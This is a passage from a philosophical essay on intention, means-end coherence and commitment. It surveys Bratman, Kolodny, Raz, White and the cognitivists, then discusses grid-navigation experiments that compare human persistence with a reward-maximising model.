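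Like means-end coherence in Bratman's theory, the requirement doesn't cover expected side effects or steps that can wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a new doctoral student, who doesn't yet have to intend to hand in her final paperwork if she trusts that she will intend to when the time comes.

The wide version also assumes that people can give up their ends. Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, discusses Kieran Setiya's example of a smoker who can change neither his intention to smoke nor his belief that he must intend to buy a pack in order to smoke. He can become coherent only by intending to buy one. So if he ought to be coherent, it seems he ought to intend to buy cigarettes, which is hard to believe. A defender of the wide version could reply that an attitude nobody can revise isn't an intention. Brunero answers that this attitude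 would still guide the smoker's actions as an intention does, and that the smoker would still seem irrational if he did nothing to get cigarettes.

One response is that rationality may require a person to do something he has no reason to do. Broome, in *Practical reason*, likewise argues for separating rationality from normativity, meaning what people have reason to do. This leaves open why anyone should care about being coherent. Daoust reports that many philosophers, including Broome, are convinced that people ought to meet similar requirements on belief but can't find a satisfactory argument for it.

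### Doubts about the authority of coherence

Kolodny (2005) argues in *Why be rational* that there is no general reason to do what rationality requires, partly because it is unclear what that reason could be. People value friends, justice, art and science for their own sake. Brunero reports that Kolodny doubts anyone weighs being rational against these as a further value.

Kolodny thinks the pressure an incoherent person feels comes from her own beliefs about her reasons. As the booking deadline approaches, Ruth presumably thinks either that she has good reason to book or that the trip isn't worth the trouble. A friend who calls her irrational is pointing to something she already believes she ought to do. She may be wrong about that, so on this view rationality only appears to have authority over her.

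The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for Kolodny's view, using the example of a woman who knows she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry out the plan. She is still acting against her own view of her reasons, so Kolodny can't say that she is responding to it. Yet she seems to have corrected something, because her plans now fit together. It is hard to know how much weight to give this impression. Perhaps when we say she has corrected something, we only mean that her plan is now more likely to work.

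Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees that a would-be murderer can't create a reason to poison someone by making that person's death his goal. He also thinks that a murderer who fails to take the means to his end is irrational in the same way as someone who fails to take the means to a good end, but he denies that this is a special kind of irrationality. The blog post *Instrumental Rationality* (2007) quotes his example of a teacher who believes he ought to care about teaching well. The teacher shows weakness in adopting ends if he doesn't care, and the same weakness about means if he cares but doesn't write the detailed comments on essays that he believes good teaching needs.

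The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Raz the view that incoherence shows only that someone isn't functioning well as an agent. Functioning well is generally good, like having sharp eyesight, but it doesn't follow that there is a reason to do so on every occasion. Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, accepts that taking the means to one's ends is part of functioning well, but thinks this doesn't account for the full force of the means-end principle. A person who learns that her eyesight is poor hasn't learned that she ought to change anything, whereas someone who notices that her plans don't fit together does seem to have something to change.

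Tenenbaum objects to giving future-directed intentions rules of their own, not to coherence between means and ends. He agrees with Bratman that earlier theories of instrumental rationality were inadequate, but blames their overly narrow conception of action. If an action has to be done on a single occasion, Ruth needs some further state to connect Monday's decision with Friday's journey. But we could think of the trip as one long action that includes preparing for it. If she never bought a ticket, she would then be failing to take the means to something she was already doing, and we wouldn't need a separate rule about intentions to explain her mistake. This view, like Thompson's, is harder to apply to plans that need no preparation.

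### Bratman's appeal to self-governance

Bratman first defended coherence by pointing to its benefits for people who have little time to think. The charge of plan-worship applies here too. When incoherence would do no harm, Bratman must either say that Ruth should follow a generally useful rule even though it does no good in this case, or allow her to ignore it, in which case he can no longer explain why she is at fault. Bratman now accepts that the pragmatic reasons for being a planner don't fully explain the force of these norms in each case.

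The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that Kolodny doubts whether the habit is useful. People can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude, as the woman with the poison does, so coherence may not bring them closer to doing what they have reason to do.

Some philosophers derive the demand for coherence from norms on belief, but Bratman wants to justify it on practical grounds. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), he argues that people normally have a reason to be coherent in each particular case, which is that it is part of governing themselves. As Brunero sets it out, the argument relies on Harry Frankfurt's idea that someone who governs himself must have a place where he stands:

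1. Ruth governs herself in some matter only if there is a place where she stands on it.
2. If she intends to travel but doesn't intend to do what she knows she must intend to do in order to travel, her plans partly include the trip and partly exclude it.
3. There is then no clear answer to where she stands on the trip, so she isn't governing herself in this matter.
4. She has a reason to govern herself.
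5. So she has a reason not to have plans like these.

Ruth can satisfy this reason by giving up the trip, so it doesn't automatically count in favour of buying a ticket. Bratman also answers the example of the smoker. He thinks the smoker is under a kind of compulsion and so can't govern himself in this matter. The smoker therefore lacks the usual reason to be coherent, so he has no reason of that kind to buy cigarettes. Brunero objects that a person may be unable to revise an intention even when he is under no compulsion. For example, somebody might be standing by to stop the smoker from changing his mind, though the smoker never tries to. If the smoker calmly works out that he needs to buy a pack, he seems to be governing himself.

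Brunero also objects that someone can be incoherent even when there is no doubt about where she stands. Ruth might talk happily about the trip to everyone she knows and still put off deciding about the ticket until it was too late. Her friends would say she was fully committed to the trip.

Brunero thinks Bratman's account would also condemn too many people. Sally is drawn to a career in philosophy, but also to a job in Silicon Valley that would let her give far more to charity. She might choose philosophy and remain torn. If incoherence is wrong because it leaves it unclear where a person stands, she has a similar reason to get rid of her mixed feelings, though they seem perfectly reasonable. Frankfurt thinks ambivalence is irrational because it stops people from pursuing their goals effectively. Brunero replies that rational people don't have to choose the most effective means. For example,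 a lecturer who wants more graduate students in his classes isn't irrational if he declines to bribe them with good grades.

Bratman could try to answer both objections by counting only people's plans. Once Sally has chosen philosophy and is applying to graduate schools, her plans clearly favour it, whatever she feels. Ruth's plans don't clearly favour the trip, however much she talks about it. But then having a place to stand would be little more than having coherent plans, and Bratman would need a further argument that people without coherent plans aren't governing themselves.

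### North to a friend, south to a museum

Even if Ruth has a reason to make her plans coherent, she may not have a reason to buy the ticket. Her choice between equally attractive visits to two friends already raised a problem for the idea that whatever makes a visit worthwhile is also a reason to buy the ticket. White develops this problem with his own example of a choice.

Suppose a man has a free afternoon and could either visit his friend Gilly, who lives to the north, across the river, or see a Van Gogh exhibition at the Art Institute, to the south. He doesn't have time for both, and he has chosen the exhibition. Seeing Gilly would still be worthwhile, and he would still have to cross the river to do so. He therefore seems to have a reason to cross, even though crossing would take him away from the museum.

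Raz has a partial answer. He holds that if someone has a good enough reason to do something, she has a reason to carry out any one of the plans that would make it possible, even if doing it isn't one of her ends. When two films are equally good, she has a reason to buy a ticket for either. Once she has bought one, the case for that film is stronger, and she no longer has a reason to buy a ticket for the other. But he adds that she has a reason to take a single step in a plan only if she has adopted the plan and is pursuing it. White hasn't adopted the plan of visiting Gilly, so he has no reason to cross the river. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why adopting a plan should matter if intentions aren't reasons.

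White reports that Kolodny and Brunero think intending an end matters because a person's intentions are evidence of what she will do next, and so of whether a step will be useful. On Kolodny's principle, a reason to achieve an end is also a reason to take a step that has some chance of helping. The strength of this second reason depends on that chance and on the strength of the first. If White is going to the museum, crossing the river almost certainly won't lead to an afternoon with Gilly, so he has very little reason to cross.

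The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter that gives this view some support. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepted, he would very probably never write the review. He seems to have less reason to accept than a colleague who would write it.

White objects that the evidential view allows people to strengthen their reasons by making a decision. Suppose that someone can achieve X only by doing a, b and c, which together are enough, and can achieve Y in the same way by doing d, e and f. She can't achieve both. In simplified form, his argument is:

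1. The reasons for X give her a reason to do a if and only if she can justifiably expect that she would also do b and c.
2. The reasons for Y give her a reason to do d if and only if she can justifiably expect that she would also do e and f.
3. If she intends X, she can expect to follow a with b and c, but not d with e and f.
4. So if she intends X, she has a reason to do a and no reason to do d.

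The argument works even if Y is much better than X. Kolodny requires only some chance that a step will help, so she has some reason to take steps towards either end. Suppose the reasons for X have a strength of 6 and those for Y a strength of 10. If she intends X, she has a 90% chance of completing X after doing a and a 10% chance of completing Y after doing d. Multiplying strength by probability gives her a reason of 5.4 to do a and only 1 to do d. If she had intended Y and the chances were reversed, the figures would be 0.6 and 9. So intending the worse end gives her a stronger reason to take steps towards it than towards the better one. White allows that a large enough difference in value could prevent this. If the reasons for Y had a strength of 60, she would have a reason of 6 to do d even while intending X, which is more than her reason of 5.4 to do a.

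A defender of the evidential view can say that the agent should compare complete plans. Doing d, e and f is still better than doing a, b and c, and the figure for d is low only because there is little use in doing d and then stopping. White objects to someone using a forecast based on her own intention to decide whether she has good enough reason to carry it out, though he doesn't deny that intentions are evidence of what people will do. If she doubts that the steps towards X are worth taking, she should also doubt whether to pursue X, and being stubborn about X doesn't answer her doubts. This is persuasive as long as she can still change her mind, but less so for Procrastinate if he knows from long experience that he won't write the review, whatever he decides today.

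White himself proposes that a reason to take the means is a reason to take them for the sake of the end. If someone has a reason to achieve an end and some step is necessary for it, then she has a reason to take that step in order to achieve the end. For example, if it would be nice to see Gilly, that gives White a reason to walk north in order to see her, whatever he intends. But that gives him no reason to walk north in order to reach the museum. He compares this with having a reason to arrive just before a nine o'clock meeting. Anyone who arrives then also arrives before noon, but someone who turns up at eleven hasn't done what she had reason to do.

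This proposal avoids bootstrapping because the man with the tiles has no reason to rotate them, and so no reason to tear them up in order to rotate them. White extends the proposal to steps that aren't necessary, provided they aren't superfluous. For example, a man who wants to thank someone could take her to dinner or send a card. He has a reason to book a table as part of thanking her by taking her to dinner, even though he could thank her without booking one.

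The proposal also helps to explain what is wrong with walking north after choosing the museum. Following Bratman, White says that his intention to go to the museum sets the problem of how to get there. As long as he isn't reconsidering that intention, his options are to walk north to get there or to walk south to get there, and he has no reason to walk north to get there. But if he decides to visit Gilly after all, he can walk north to see her, which he does have a reason to do. White's account therefore explains why Ruth would be wrong to buy a ticket to one friend's city while intending to visit another friend elsewhere, but not why she should stay with her first choice.

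White considers an objection based on an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. His doctor would give it only out of revenge. The objection is that it would be absurd to conclude that she has no reason to give him the drug. White answers that she has a reason to give it in order to relieve the pain, whatever she intends, but if she gives it for revenge, she hasn't done what she had reason to do. A critic may still find it odd that the patient's suffering doesn't count in favour of what she actually does, since he gets the same relief either way.

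## Whether intending is a kind of predicting

Kolodny and Brunero treat Ruth's intention to travel as evidence that she will travel. Cognitivists about intention make a stronger claim, that intending to travel is, or at least includes, believing that one will. If cognitivists are right, a plan constrains later reasoning partly in the way any belief about the future does, and Davidson was wrong to say that people can intend things they doubt they will do.

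### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe describes a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists are the same. But suppose both say "butter" and the man has bought margarine. The detective should cross out "butter" and write "margarine". It would be absurd for the shopper to do the same to his own list. He should take the margarine back and get some butter. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a difference in "direction of fit".

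An intention can't be only a forecast, because the two go wrong in different ways. Anscombe says that when a shopper buys something that isn't on his list, his mistake is one of performance, not judgement. Likewise, if Ruth intends to catch Friday's train but stays in bed, the fault lies in what she does. A neighbour who predicted that she would leave at ten only has a false prediction to correct.

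Anscombe's shopping-list example doesn't show that the shopper has no belief about what he will buy. She counted expressions of intention as predictions, along with orders and what she called estimates of the future. The example also doesn't show what sort of state an intention is, because a mere wish for butter has the same direction of fit. And it applies only while the shopper still means to buy what is on his list. If butter has doubled in price, he may sensibly cross it out, but we can't tell from the example when he should.

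### Why intending looks like believing

The philosopher H. P. Grice noticed in 1971 that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". If Ruth said this to her friend about Friday, the friend would wonder whether she had made up her mind. A cognitivist can explain the oddity by saying that the speaker expresses a belief in the first half of the sentence and withdraws it in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention adds that people usually announce an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which sounds like a statement of belief.

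Davidson answered that the belief may come from the saying and not from the intention. When Ruth says "I'll be there", she invites her friend to rely on her, so she shouldn't say it unless she believes it. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, reply that this leaves Davidson with no way for people to express an intention. He could suggest "I intend to come", but they think this usually signals less than full commitment, much as "I believe it's raining" is weaker than "It's raining". That may be so, but it weakens Grice's evidence. In one of their own examples, Annie says of a party, "I intend to go, but I am not sure I will", and they find nothing wrong with her remark.

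There are two further arguments for the view that intending is a kind of predicting. In the first, a friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding because she may want to share a hotel room. Her question is about what will happen, but Daniel answers it by considering whether he would enjoy the wedding and what it would cost, not by looking up how many weddings he has missed. This makes sense if deciding to go is the same thing as coming to believe that he will. The second argument, which Harman also used, is that people plan around their intentions as they plan around their beliefs.

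These arguments show that intentions and beliefs normally go together, but a person who makes a decision and then infers what she will do would behave in much the same way. *Why cognitivism?* concludes that none of the standard arguments, including those from expression and planning, gives a good reason to accept cognitivism. In *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, Hauthaler (2023) grants that Marušić and Schwenkler's theory is simple and elegant but argues that it fails to explain several features of intention and its expression.

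Cognitivists also have to say which beliefs are intentions, since the unwilling addict's belief that he will take the drug isn't one. Gilbert Harman first described intentions as conclusions of practical reasoning. He later described them as beliefs that can guide and motivate action through such reasoning, a definition that also covers intentions people form on the spur of the moment. Kieran Setiya likewise requires that the belief be able to motivate the action it is about.

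In his early theory, David Velleman tries to explain how an expectation can move someone to act. He thinks people want to know what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect to do. If Ruth expects to board a train, boarding it satisfies this desire. An intention is then an expectation that makes itself true in this way, and that the person has because she wants it to come true. Bratman objects that the same desire should also make unwelcome expectations motivating, so that someone who expects to trip over a step would have some motive to trip over it. Velleman can deny that she intends to trip, since she doesn't want to, but he still has to explain why her expectation doesn't motivate her to do it.

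Marušić and Schwenkler look instead at why a person holds the belief. A student's belief that she will fail an exam is an intention if she holds it because she sees some point in failing. The addict's belief rests on evidence about his addiction, so it is only a forecast.

### From coherent beliefs to means-end coherence

Several philosophers, including Harman and Setiya, use the connection with belief to explain why people should be means-end coherent. Suppose that it is almost midnight on Wednesday, when booking closes, and Ruth still intends to visit her friend but hasn't decided to book a ticket. One version of the argument is:

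1. Ruth intends to visit her friend, so she believes that she will.
2. She believes that she will visit only if she now intends to book.
3. These two beliefs imply that she intends to book.
4. When a question matters to someone, she should accept what her beliefs plainly imply about it or give up one of those beliefs.
5. Ruth doesn't intend to book. If she knows this, she has three beliefs that can't all be true.
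6. So she should form the intention to book, give up the visit, or stop believing that she needs to book.

Step 6 gives Ruth the same three options as the wide version of the requirement. The argument also explains why the requirement is strict, since no amount of annoyance with the booking site can make her inconsistent beliefs consistent. Strong consistency follows even more directly. If she intended both to visit her friend and to go to Friday's concert, she would believe that she was going to do both and also that she couldn't.

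Bratman's "Intention, Belief, and Instrumental Rationality" (2009) points out that people can be wrong about their own intentions. Suppose Ruth has talked about booking so often that she believes she has settled on it, although she hasn't. She believes that she will visit, that she will visit only if she intends to book, and that she intends to book. The last belief is false, but the three are consistent. Ruth is still means-end incoherent, because she intends to visit but doesn't intend to book, which she thinks is a necessary means. Her fault therefore can't be that her beliefs are incoherent.

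A cognitivist can reply that people usually know what they intend, and that Ruth should too. But a person who misreads her own mind is mistaken rather than incoherent, and her mistake may be excusable.

Perhaps the argument could leave out beliefs about intentions and rely on the view that an intention is a belief about what one will do. Ruth believes that she will visit and that she will visit only if she books, so she should believe that she will book. But this belief could be a forecast, which she makes because she always gives in at the last minute, without having decided to book. By the same reasoning, she should also believe that her loud front door will wake the neighbour on Friday, and nobody thinks she has to intend that.

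Marušić and Schwenkler can distinguish the two beliefs. Ruth believes that she will buy the ticket as a way of getting to her friend, whereas she expects to wake the neighbour only as a result of leaving. This seems right, but then the requirement that she intend to buy the ticket comes from a rule of practical reasoning, not from the coherence of her beliefs. A cognitivist could accept this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, someone can hold that intention is a kind of belief without deriving the rules for intentions from the rules for belief.

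### Ten carbon copies

Davidson's main counterexample is a man who presses hard as he writes in order to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. If they are, Davidson says, he is making ten copies intentionally, even though all he knows is that he is trying. Bratman's cyclist, who may ride past the bookstore on automatic pilot, is instead unsure whether he will remember to try.

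Harman and Velleman reply that people in such cases intend only to try. If so, the writer would have done everything he intended even if the last five sheets came out blank, which he would surely deny. The reply doesn't help with the cyclist, because he doesn't believe he will even try to stop.

Followers of Michael Thompson point out that a person can be doing something she never completes, as when a car hits someone who is crossing a road. The writer may therefore know that he is making ten copies, even if he has to go over some of them again. In *Acting as a Reason*, Russell describes a case that is harder to explain this way, in which someone intends to repair a television by beating on it while feeling quite confident that this is making things worse. Thompson's point also helps less with the cyclist, who hasn't yet left for home.

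Setiya suggests that belief comes in degrees, and that forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act on it. The cyclist might have given himself a 5% chance of stopping before he decided to and a 40% chance afterwards. That is plausible, but it makes means-end coherence harder to derive. If Ruth is only 40% confident that she will visit and certain that she can't visit without booking, coherence requires her to be at least 40% confident that she will book, but she could be that confident while still undecided about booking.

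Marušić and Schwenkler say that in all these cases the intention and the belief are partial in the same way. Annie's intention to go to the party is weak, because she hasn't ruled out staying at home to watch Netflix. Other intentions are firm but conditional. Petra, who is worried about an airline strike, intends to fly to Paris provided there is no strike, and she fully believes that she will fly in that case. They point out that she won't book a hotel room she can't cancel. Similarly, the cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore provided his attention doesn't lapse.

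This works well for Petra, who can do nothing about the strike. But the cyclist may stick a note to his handlebars because he intends to stop at the bookstore. If he intended to stop only if he remembered, it wouldn't be clear why he should do anything to help himself remember. Marušić and Schwenkler could say that he also intends to remember, but he doubts that he will, so that intention would need a condition too. Davidson had a similar reason for keeping such conditions out of his intention to eat a hearty breakfast.

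Their treatment of temptation is more doubtful. They hold that a person who thinks she may give in has only a weak intention to hold out. At the end of *Intention*, Anscombe discusses people who expect to do one thing and intend to do the opposite, such as a man who is certain he will break down under torture but is determined not to. One could reply that breaking down under torture isn't up to him, but that reply is less convincing for a smoker on her tenth attempt to stop. She may have thrown away her cigarettes and told her friends, and still think, after nine failures, that she will probably start again. Calling her intention weak seems to confuse how firmly she intends to stop with how likely she is to succeed.

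### Believing without evidence

Grice thought that cognitivism would turn decisions into "licensed wishful thinking". Just before Ruth decides on Monday, her evidence doesn't show that she will go on Friday, because she could as easily stay at home. If deciding to go is coming to believe that she will, she forms this belief without enough evidence and because she wants it to be true. She would plainly be irrational if she formed her beliefs about Friday's weather this way.

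Velleman and Harman answer that Ruth's belief about Friday differs from a belief about the weather because it helps to make itself true. Once she has formed it, and knows that such beliefs usually lead her to act, she has good evidence for it. Russell, following the philosopher Rae Langton, objects that this makes every decision a leap of faith, because when Ruth forms the belief she doesn't yet have the evidence that is supposed to justify it.

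Setiya answers that knowing how to do something can entitle a person to believe that she will do it. Russell objects, first, that people sensibly form intentions before they have the know-how, as when someone decides to dance the tango at her wedding and then takes lessons. Second, when a person knows how to do either of two things, her know-how doesn't favour believing that she will do one rather than the other. Ruth, for example, knows equally well how to catch a train and how to stay at home.

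Marušić and Schwenkler deny that Ruth needs evidence that she will go. As long as going is up to her, there is no independent fact about Friday for evidence to reveal, and she has to settle whether she will go by asking whether the trip is worthwhile. On their view, the value of going supports her belief that she will go, but the value of holding that belief does not. They can therefore agree with Kavka that someone with no reason to drink the toxin can't intend to drink it just because the intention would be rewarded.

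This is a good description of how Ruth makes up her mind, but whether the resulting belief is true depends partly on things she doesn't control. It will be false if the trains stop running or she sleeps through her alarm. *Intention as Belief* (2021) narrows the gap between her decision and what will happen by proposing that, in the basic case, "she intends to go", "she believes she is going to go" and "she is going to go" all describe the same thing. A strong belief gives Ruth a real tendency to go. But something can still prevent her, so she needs some evidence before she tells her friend to expect her.

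Grice himself thought that people infer what they will do. Ruth knows that she has decided to go, and she knows something about the trains and how often she keeps to her decisions, so she concludes that she will go. This account needs no special kind of belief, and it explains why a forgetful person is less confident than Ruth. It also offers an explanation of the odd remark Grice noticed. People who have decided to do something usually expect to do it, so someone who says she might not leaves her listener wondering what is likely to go wrong.

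Russell finds this kind of account disappointing because it gives up the idea that an agent's knowledge of what she is doing helps bring about her action. That seems a small loss if the intention itself brings about the action. Cognitivists are right that intentions and forecasts usually go together, but the cases of the smoker and the cyclist make it hard to believe the two are the same state.

### Will I do it, and will it work?

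The writer and the cyclist are unsure about different predictions. The writer is confident that he will press hard but doubts that this will produce ten copies. The cyclist knows that stopping would get him into the bookstore but doubts that he will stop.

Suppose a cyclist intends to pick up a book on his way home, but learns that he forgets two errands out of three. He can write himself a note. He could instead accept the forecast and plan an evening without the book, but he would then be treating his own behaviour as if it were outside his control. Marušić and Schwenkler think that people who use evidence to settle what is up to them are in what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith. But a forecast about oneself can be useful, since the cyclist wouldn't write the note if he had never considered his record.

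A fall in the second prediction, that the act will succeed, can have several effects. Suppose the writer values ten legible copies at 10 and has no use for fewer. Writing out the document costs him 2 in effort, and he is 90% confident that all ten copies will come through in one go. His plan is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. He could instead write the document twice and make five copies each time. He is 95% confident of each batch, so this is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 10 − 4, or about 5. (All these numbers are invented.)

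He then notices that the paper is thicker than he thought. What he should do depends on how far his confidence falls and whether he has time to write the document twice:

| Chance of ten copies in one go | Time to write it twice? | Value of one go | Value of two batches | What he should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Yes | 5.5 | 5 | Carry on as planned |
| 40% | Yes | 2 | 5 | Keep the end and make two batches |
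| 40% | No | 2 | Not possible | Carry on as planned |
| 15% | No | −0.5 | Not possible | Give up on ten copies |

In the first case, the news changes neither his end nor his means. In the second, he still intends to make ten copies but changes how he will do it. In the fourth, the news defeats his intention because the attempt is no longer worth the effort. If he came to believe that ten copies were impossible, he would have to give up the intention however little effort the attempt took.

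The third case is awkward for cognitivists. The writer thinks he will probably fail, but it is still reasonable for him to continue, and he presses as hard as he can because he is aiming to make ten copies. Marušić and Schwenkler would say that he intends to make ten copies only on the condition that the marks get through the paper, but getting them through is what he is trying to do.

His confidence that he will write out the document stays high in the first three cases. It drops sharply in the fourth, but only because he has decided not to write it. A colleague who had only predicted ten copies would lower her estimate in every case, just as the detective corrects his list.

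## Telling commitment from repeated optimisation by behaviour

When the writer's chance of making ten copies in one go fell to 75%, he carried on as planned. A colleague watching him couldn't have told whether he was committed to his plan. Writing the document once was still worth more than making two batches, so a writer who recalculated from scratch would have done the same.

A step-by-step optimiser keeps heading for its goal as long as that goal stays best, and a goal often becomes more attractive as the agent gets closer to it. Suppose an agent stands midway between two goals, A and B, five steps from each. Reaching either is worth 10 and each step costs 1, so both options are worth 5. The agent steps towards A, perhaps at random. A is now four steps away and worth 6, while B is six steps away and worth 4. Each further step towards A widens the gap, so the agent walks straight to A without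 needing to remember that it chose A.

### A push in the wrong direction

Now suppose that on the agent's first step towards A, a gust of wind pushes it one step towards B instead. A is now six steps away, so going on to A is worth 10 − 6 = 4. B is four steps away and worth 10 − 4 = 6. The optimiser heads for B. A committed agent may go on to A, although it ends up with 2 less.

This seems to separate the two agents, but only if changing course takes no effort beyond the steps themselves. If working out a new route takes as much effort as three steps, turning to B is worth only 3, and the optimiser also carries on to A.

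| Agent | Going on to A | Turning to B | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser that replans for free | 4 | 6 | Turns to B |
| Optimiser that pays 3 to replan | 4 | 3 | Goes on to A |
| Committed agent | 4 | Needn't work it out | May go on to A |

Moving B closer isn't enough to tell commitment from repeated optimisation. With B two steps away, turning to it is worth 10 − 2 − 3 = 5, so the second optimiser switches. But a committed agent may also reconsider when the improvement is that large.

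Changing how much effort replanning takes is more informative. An experimenter could draw both routes on the ground, so that the agent has nothing to work out. The second optimiser should then switch at once, but a committed agent might carry on, at least for a while, because it has a habit of leaving its plans alone. This is a demanding test, since Bratman originally defended such habits partly because thinking takes effort. An agent committed for that reason might learn to reconsider more often where thinking takes less effort.

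### What a test should look for

The planning theory and its rivals suggest five criteria for a test of commitment:

1. The plan raises questions of means. If a wall blocks the way to A, the agent looks for a way round it and doesn't study the route to B as well.
2. The plan screens out incompatible options. The agent turns down an errand that would take it away from A without working out what the errand is worth. To detect this, an experimenter has to know what the agent considered, for example from its eye movements or computations.
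3. The plan holds against small improvements, as when B becomes slightly better than A.
4. The plan yields to evidence of impossibility. An agent that goes on pushing against a wall after learning that nobody can get through it is stuck.
5. Neither current value nor the cost of replanning explains the agent's persistence.

The fifth criterion is the hardest to meet. One way to test it would be to assign goal A to one of two similar agents and goal B to the other by coin toss, then put both in the same place with the same information. If each pursues its own goal, even when replanning carries no penalty, the earlier assignments are still affecting what they do. If the agents had chosen their own goals, the one that chose A might have liked A more.

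Persistence can also come from focused attention. According to the blog post *the will*, an active intention directs attention towards whatever serves it and suppresses competing plans for movement, so focus tends to sustain itself. This may be how commitment works in people over a few seconds, but it wouldn't explain why Ruth still turns down lunch on Wednesday after spending Tuesday evening thinking about something else.

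A lapse also does not prove that the agent was only optimising. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) describes someone who settles on a career and never reconsiders it. Months later, she has learned nothing decisive, but she remembers the disappointments more vividly and no longer feels motivated to follow the plan. Her commitment has faded, but an experimenter who looked only at her final choice might wrongly conclude that she had compared careers again and found a better one.

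### Two restaurants on a grid

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, gave people almost exactly the choice between A and B. Fifty students moved a hungry figure around a 15-by-15 grid, starting equally far from two restaurants. The researchers told them to reach either restaurant in as few steps as possible and warned them that the figure had a 10% chance of drifting off course on each step. The instructions didn't mention intention or commitment.

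Each student played ten rounds, and the drifts in the first nine were random. In the tenth, the computer waited until the student first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then pushed the figure one square the opposite way. This left the chosen restaurant two steps farther away than the other. No student noticed anything unusual about this round.

The researchers ran the same rounds with a computer model of an agent that maximises expected reward. The model treats the task as a Markov decision process, which describes a situation by its possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Before it starts, the model calculates the value of every move from every square. It then usually makes the best move, with a little randomness to imitate human error.

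The students and the model behaved much alike in the first nine rounds, reaching the restaurant they had first headed for 96% and 92% of the time, respectively. In the tenth round, a push made the other restaurant the better choice. Even so, 35 of the 50 students (70%) went on to the restaurant they had first headed for, while the model did so in none of 50 runs.

So current value, at least as the model measured it, doesn't explain what most students did. But the stakes were small for the students. In the model, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, so a restaurant two steps farther away is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% as much. For a student, the extra distance meant two more key presses, and although the instructions had promised a bonus for efficiency, everyone received the same bonus in the end. A slight reluctance to change course could be enough to explain the result. The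 model can't show whether it was, because it has the best move from every square already computed and never has to replan.

Cheng and colleagues accept that saving effort could explain why people carried on, but they doubt that it fully explains it, since planning a route across an empty grid is easy. They also cite an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which people chose between helping a hungry kitten and helping a lost one. Adults and young children tended to stick with their first choice after it came to demand more of them than the other, though the task required hardly any planning.

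A second experiment tested whether people would give up options in advance. Barriers on the grid created a junction with two equally short paths, one leading to a single restaurant and the other leaving both reachable. The model favoured neither path. The 20 participants showed no statistically reliable preference when they met the junction at the start or after one step. But when they met it after two steps, they chose the path to a single restaurant about 65% of the time, rising to 86% after four steps and then 80% after six.

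Cheng and colleagues repeated this online with 61 people. Participants took the path to a single restaurant 64% of the time when they reached the junction after four steps, but only 34% of the time when it came at the start. When the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths led to both of them, the figures were 48% and 45%, close to chance. So the layout of the barriers doesn't explain the preference.

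These results are harder to explain by the effort of replanning. Closing off one restaurant might save a person from comparing the two again later, but noticing which path does this also takes effort. The results are also hard to explain by commitment alone, because someone who had settled on one restaurant could reach it just as quickly by either path and had no need to rule out the other restaurant. The researchers suggest that people act partly as if someone were watching and make their goals easy to read. Consistent with this, a program that guessed where the figure was going identified the destination sooner when a person controlled the figure than when the model did.

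In the last experiment, which was more like Pac-Man, the grid always showed two dots. Whenever a player ate one, a new dot appeared and the other stayed where it was. If the 20 players had already planned to go to the remaining dot next, they should have favoured it over the new one. When the dots were equally far away, players chose the old one somewhat more than half the time. They also set off towards it faster, after 353 milliseconds on average versus 405 for a new dot. When one dot was five steps farther away than the other, players chose the farther dot 17% of the time if it was old and 4% if it was new.

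The players therefore kept their preference when the improvement was small and usually dropped it when the improvement was large, which fits the third criterion. But they had also been able to look at the old dot for longer, and if they had already worked out how to reach it, going there first saved effort.

### Playing beside someone else

*Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the first experiment with 50 people playing alone. This time 56% went on to their original restaurant after the deliberate push. In the first nine rounds, these people had gone to the worse restaurant only 1.8% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

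Another 50 played alongside a program like the 2023 model but thought it was a second person. The instructions said that the players' tasks were independent and that both could go to the same restaurant. After the push, 88% persisted. Of 50 more people who played alongside a real person, 92% persisted.

The other player's presence may have strengthened people's commitment, but it may also have given them a new reason to stay on course. People tended to avoid the restaurant that the other player was heading for, and ended up at a different one in 70% of rounds with the program and 66% with another person. Someone whose partner was already heading for the nearer restaurant might therefore have kept away from it out of politeness. Politeness can't explain the whole effect, because people also persisted more when the second person just sat in the room reading a book.

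Working out a new route took about as much effort whether or not anyone was watching, so the effect of an observer counts against replanning effort as the only explanation. But these experiments don't clearly separate being committed from wanting to look decisive. Observers do seem to expect consistency. In two experiments reported in *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that participants expected people with conflicting desires to plan in line with their intentions.

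Zhai, Cheng and colleagues have also studied children. *The development of commitment* describes commitment to a partial plan as a way of curbing distracting desires. In their study, six-year-olds kept to a future goal when a better opportunity appeared, but five-year-olds did not. Children who controlled their attention better tended to be more committed.

None of these experiments closed a restaurant after someone had set out for it, so they don't show whether people would have given up on a restaurant once they had evidence that they couldn't eat there. They also recorded movements and reaction times but not the options people considered, so a player who ignored the nearer restaurant would have made the same moves on the grid as one who considered it and decided not to switch.

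### The intention quotient

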